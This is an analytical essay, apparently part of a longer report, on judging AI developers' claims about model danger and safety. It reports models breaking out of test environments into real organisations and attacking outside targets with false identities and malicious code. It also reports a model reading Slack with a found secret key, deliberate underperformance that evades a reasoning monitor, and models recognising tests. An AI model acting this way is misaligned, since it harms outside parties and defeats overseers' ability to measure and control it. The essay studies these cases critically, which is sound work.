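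The December test was harder. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both new models took over the network in every completed run. With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate under the same conditions is at least about 78%, at 95% confidence.

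Those conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and its report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not reflect public use. Scott advises checking who ran the test behind such claims, but here how they ran it matters at least as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an error in the setup had given the model a head start, and that no security team was watching. Hobbs had a similar advantage when the arbitrators left him alone with Bramah's padlock.

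The test still shows that a model can find its own way through a network that nobody made vulnerable on purpose. The quickest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of its hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top tier.

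### Tests that reached real organisations

The events described so far took place in simulations or on software whose owners had agreed to repairs. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not know at the time who was behind the attack.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability internally after reducing their tendency to refuse such work. The models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

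The Hugging Face break-in was unstaged. Nobody had written a story that led the models there, which answers part of the criticism of the blackmail scenario. However, OpenAI had told the models to attack software and had removed many of their usual restraints. OpenAI's August follow-up, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows how unusual the conditions were. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another on an improvised message board. The break-in came mostly from agents that kept working on problems they could not solve.

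OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how often attacks would still occur. If a model attacked infrastructure in one test run in 100, a hundredfold drop would reduce that to one in 10,000, and a service that handled a million such tasks would still have 100 incidents. The comparison also used hacking tests, which few customers run.

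OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models compromised real organisations during hacking exercises run with Irregular. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding that left the test environment connected to the internet. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring, although Anthropic noted that they still had their safety training.

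Unusually, Anthropic gave the total number of runs. Willison (2026) quotes its count of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the rate should be calculated using only the runs that could reach the internet. If there were only 1,000 of those, the rate would be about one in 167.

Meta's case is the least well documented. Scott reports in *Meta pinned its model breakout on Irregular* that Meta blamed Irregular after its Muse Spark model escaped a test environment and hacked a third party. Scott also writes that OpenAI's models had breached the same Irregular environment, but OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in resulted from an internal test on infrastructure that OpenAI ran. This error is a reason not to rely on the article for the details of Meta's incident.

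AI agents also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of the AI Security Institute's routine tests. In October, the institute published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The institute had no product to promote, and the disclosure was embarrassing for a body whose job is to test models safely.

### The case that danger claims are marketing

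Critics give several reasons to think that developers publicise danger because they benefit from it. The simplest is that a model's danger is evidence of its power. Scott calls a safety disclosure a product advertisement, and cites press coverage that treated the Hugging Face break-in as proof of how strong OpenAI's models were. Danger is in fact evidence of power. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident implied that abilities measured in tests carry over to the real world.

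A claim can be good advertising and still be correct. In Grossman's example, a seller with a full box of apples profits by telling the truth. The commercial motive should make readers suspect a developer of selecting evidence more than inventing it. In April, for example, Anthropic chose which flaws to describe, and none of them were in curl.

A second argument is that investors may pay more for shares in a company that seems to be ahead. Supporters point to timing. Scott notes that Meta announced a new version of Muse Spark just as news of its incident was spreading. This is weak evidence, because large developers make announcements often. If a company makes one every six weeks, a random day has a one-in-three chance of falling within a week of an announcement. Investors may also be less impressed than the argument assumes. Those who read that a company's models broke into another firm learn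 that the models are capable, but also that the company could not contain them and may have to pay for the damage.

Critics disagree about what AI companies want from regulation. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, attributes some of the alarm over Mythos to a publicity campaign "intended to support regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the firms they are supposed to restrain. Strict licensing, for instance, would cost a small rival proportionately more than a large company. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks instead that talk of distant catastrophe helps companies escape rules on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He writes that AI companies direct attention to harms that have not happened yet, whereas tobacco companies asked for more research into harms that scientists had already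 found.

Both could be true of different companies or different laws. But a theory is hard to test if both support for rules and resistance to them count as proof of self-interest. Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly that European politicians adopted the language of extinction in 2023 and later weakened the AI Act. He does not claim to have found a plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed that the message worked. His argument also fits predictions of human extinction better than the flaw in OpenBSD, which existed and needed fixing.

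### What the warnings cost

OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It reported significant costs and delays. This is some evidence that danger claims are not only advertising, because companies should stop making claims that are only advertising when they become expensive.

Some of these measures were narrower than the headlines suggested. Scott writes that OpenAI paused its next model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also says that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model had reached its highest level of danger, which means that OpenAI lacked the evidence to exclude the possibility.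 The institute's December result later made the concern look reasonable but did not settle it, because the network had no defenders.

It is unclear how much revenue Anthropic gave up by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone. The $100 million in credits was valued at list price, not at the cost of running the model, and Anthropic had already set a fee for partners once the credits ran out. Restricting access can also help sell a model, since exclusivity may appeal to large customers. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies. By October, Anthropic was offering its most capable models to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

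Sceptics could also cite the release of GPT-5.5 as a natural experiment, since it didn't cause a catastrophe. This is modest evidence, because GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos more closely than the version Anthropic gave to its partners, and a few weeks without a disaster rule out only very frequent disasters.

Outside confirmation is a better answer to the charge of marketing than pointing out that disclosure hurts the developer. Hugging Face reported the break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved, so OpenAI cannot have invented it for publicity. But that report also makes OpenAI's confession less impressive, because investigators might have traced the attack anyway. Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent about its own incidents, though once OpenAI had spoken, people would have started to ask what other developers had found. Grossman and Milgrom described this pressure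 to disclose.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Frightening headlines are about equally likely whether a developer is candid or merely promoting itself, so they barely help readers tell which it is. Details that a publicist would have cut are more informative. OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had noticed in late May, seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, that models were reaching the internet without permission, and that the people who handled a related security incident in July had not understood what this meant. It also admitted that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. If a candid company would publish such admissions 80% of the time and a self-promoting one 20%, a reader who initially thought the two equally likely should become 80% confident that the company was being candid.

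Other evidence will take longer. Anthropic's hashes commit it to particular discoveries, so as it releases the documents, anyone can check them and count how many of the flaws were as serious as it claimed. Outside testers can repeat a developer's measurements with the same budget for old and new models, which would settle the question about finding flaws that Epoch AI had to leave open. Critics could choose some of the software to test, so that the sample included more cases like curl.

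Reports of unalarming results would be the most useful evidence of why a company warns the public about its models. A company that warns out of concern should also report when a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, or when an alarming result fails to recur, whereas a company that uses danger to sell would have little reason to. Developers could make the comparison possible by naming their tests before they train a model and publishing every result.

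## AI developers' claims that their models are safe

The companies that warn about their models also sell them, so at each launch they have to argue that the new model is safe enough to release. They mostly do this in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

A developer typically starts its argument by defining a dangerous ability. It then runs tests that stand in for that ability and sets a threshold for each test. If the model scores below the thresholds, the developer concludes that it does not have the ability at a dangerous level. If the model scores above them, the developer argues that its safeguards are strong enough.

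### Four biology tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two levels of biological danger. At the High level, a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. At the Critical level, it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI treated Astra as High and concluded that it was not Critical because it did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests for that level.

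| What the model had to predict | Critical threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which animals' cells certain bat viruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a bacterial virus will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | 11.35 |

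Three of the tests used unpublished laboratory data, so Astra could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI also ran those three on a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and its table gives the better of the two scores.

A low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the test would have revealed that ability. OpenAI accepts that its results are a lower bound, since better prompting or more time might raise them. It also found that Astra can deliberately underperform. When researchers told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately poor answers. OpenAI wrote that if the model underperformed covertly, the company would probably be "unable to catch it reliably". There is no sign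 that Astra deliberately underperformed on the biology tests, where nobody had told it to.

A score can be uninformative even without deception. In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target. It scored 0.0%, while random guessing would average 20%, so the result is poor evidence of how much Astra knows about proteins.

The thresholds are also partly guesswork. OpenAI based three of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called them preliminary. No experiment connects a score of 0.60 on the protein test with the ability to help design a pathogen, so a model might become dangerous at a lower or higher score.

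The tests also do not cover the whole definition of Critical. All four involve predicting laboratory results, and none requires the model to carry out an engineering project. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before release, gave it a task closer to engineering and found that Astra was the first model to produce workable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power. By contrast, Astra clearly beat its predecessor on only one of OpenAI's four tests.

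To conclude from four low scores that its model is not Critical, OpenAI would need to estimate how often a model with the dangerous ability would miss all four thresholds. Suppose a harmless model misses them all 95% of the time. If a dangerous model does so 5% of the time, a harmless model is 19 times as likely to produce these scores, but if a dangerous model does so 50% of the time, a harmless one is less than twice as likely to produce them. OpenAI gives no such estimate. At the High level, it responded to doubts about its tests by assuming the worst and adding safeguards, but it did not do the same at the Critical level.

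### The reports of 2025

The Astra card is still better than the reports developers published in 2025, which mostly did not support their conclusions about dangerous abilities. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four tests, and the company did not explain why it thought o3 was still below its threshold. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human scores or saying what result would change its conclusion. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

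Some developers also got much lower scores from their models than other people did. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a model that had earlier scored 0.51 for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Google DeepMind's score on its own research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Outsiders can catch errors like these once a model is public, but that is too late to affect the decision to release it.

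OpenAI has since fixed part of this. Each biology test in the Astra card has a numerical threshold, and OpenAI derived those for the High level from human experts' scores. OpenAI also reports what the score would be if every refusal counted as a correct answer, so refusals can't make a model seem less capable than it is. On one set of 60 questions, this raises Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold.

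### What a score of zero excludes

OpenAI's announcement of the model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the most aligned in the world, meaning the best at doing what people intend. The first evidence it offered was a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI chose very hard hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. (The system card gives 55% for Sol and a later rerun gave 60%, but Astra's figure stayed at zero.)

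Other percentages in the OpenAI card imply at least 400 runs of this test. If the runs were independent, the rule of three puts Astra's attack rate below about 0.75%, a large improvement on Sol. Independence is doubtful if many of the runs shared a task.

It is less clear that Astra would avoid other kinds of overreach. Before the launch, the AI Security Institute gave it hard hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included inventing false identities and offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The same card reports a 0% rate for one kind of overreach during hacking tests and 12% for another, and OpenAI led its announcement with the 0%. Six days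 after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

An appendix on "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, reports more tests with no failures. OpenAI gave dots misleading hints in 151 tasks and reported a misalignment rate of "0.00%". A clean result on 151 tasks excludes only rates above about 2%, so the two decimal places overstate its precision. In another test, dots received 16,600 malicious emails and none of the attacks succeeded. If each email is a separate trial, the failure rate is below about one in 5,500. But the emails came in 100 runs, and if emails in the same run tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 3%.

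OpenAI's best evidence about ordinary use comes from a test in which it counted failures. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each carry out the next step in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

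A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's. Astra's advantage would disappear if the monitor were less than half as likely to notice its misbehaviour as Sol's. It seems unlikely that this weakness alone made detection so uneven, but a smaller difference could still account for part of the gap.

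### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of comparison

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before the planned release of the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. The model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%. The headlines *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) and *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) mention the reduction but not the increase over the previous model.

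Both comparisons are correct. The drop from 90.5% to 81% is the right one for judging whether removing the material worked. The rise from 33% to 81% matters more to someone worried about attacks, because it compares what a hacker can download now with what was available to download before. The drop can also sound large or small depending on how it is reported, since the model's successes fell by about a tenth while its failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

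The cut also protects less if an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time, which is higher than the untrimmed model's success rate in a single attempt. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a second attempt would help less than this calculation suggests. Because the weights are public, someone with the skill and the data could also train the missing material back in.

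Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot's account of the cut as frank but noted that it appeared in a launch post instead of a technical report. Nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out in early November.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Most scores in a system card are averages over single attempts, which can hide inconsistent performance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers calculated that if these models answered each variant in a group four times, they would get all sixteen answers right 86% of the time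 on average.

The models' mistakes cluster, so they get most groups of questions right every time and fail repeatedly on a few. If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), but the real figure is much higher. A user who knows only the average can't tell which questions the models repeatedly get wrong.

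This measures reliability, not safety. Errors such as miscounting mugs are harmless, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't measure the models' consistency on easy questions in general. People answering the original version of each question were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try.

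The same problem does affect safeguards, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of automated indirect prompt injections. If each attempt had the same small chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be lower if the successes clustered on a few tasks, as the wrong answers did in the Google test. Using attacks from Gray Swan's contests, OpenAI also estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27% for Sol.

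### When the model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike a steel flask, might behave better because it is being watched. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time, so that a pass favours "safe" by a likelihood ratio of about 5. If the unsafe model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, it will pass 92% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.08. Repeating the test does not help much, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

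The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Developers have seen the same trend. In 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenario and two similar ones. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. In the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that such remarks had become significantly more common and that the model seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. It said the effect on the model's behaviour had so far been modest.

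Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra for OpenAI. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across its tests at the highest effort setting, Apollo also found mentions of being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 51% of samples. Because of these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

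Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered that the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted real flaws in it. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, the 12% rate overstates the danger. Test awareness therefore makes demonstrations of danger somewhat less convincing, as well as demonstrations of safety. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking actions outside their task.

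One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real work. OpenAI tried this by replaying employees' tasks. A judge shown a real transcript beside a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 43% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra still mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with under 1% in the original traffic. In the tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness that the models voiced does not explain the improvement.

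A model might notice that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. Among pieces of reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol. In another experiment, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less. The absence of any mention of a test in a model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model hasn't noticed the test.

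### Rivals and invited guests

The AI Security Institute's 12% result is a good example of what outside testers add. OpenAI had tested for much the same fault and found nothing, but the institute found it by writing a test with a different temptation.

In the summer of 2025, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company also reported some results favorable to the other. Anthropic, for example, judged OpenAI's o3 to be about as well aligned as its own models or better.

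But the companies may have less reason to publicise a weakness they share, like the two carmakers whose batteries could catch fire. Each also needed the other's cooperation to relax the safeguards, and either could refuse next time.

Most outside testers depend on the developer in the same way. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and safety organisations of its choosing test Astra. Apollo had three days for testing and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. The AI Security Institute ran out of time to test how well monitors catch Astra during long tasks. Four private companies looked for ways around Astra's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI does not name the companies, so readers cannot judge how good they were.

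The developer often reports the results too. OpenAI printed the institute's unflattering figures and Apollo's warning, which is a reason to trust its summary of the outside work, but readers still see the findings in a document the company wrote. Anthropic likewise wrote in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that METR's findings were consistent with one of its own assessments. In the same passage, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking tests.

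People who test a released model without the developer's invitation run into its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators tried to measure that model, Anthropic's filters kept flagged prompts from reaching it. Evaluators using the programming interface got a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and in Claude Code only a separate log recorded the switch. An evaluator who missed the log entry would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. The filters serve a purpose, but they also make it harder to test the underlying model independently.

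### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

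The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

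The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something they should not, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who are causing it trouble. Outsiders cannot tell which happened here without knowing what the three shared and whether the rules allowed it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, a question that matters regardless of who was right.

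The firings did not stop METR's inquiry into the break-in, because METR had already published its detailed report in late August, but they could affect the next inquiry. Outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them which records exist and where to look, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less.
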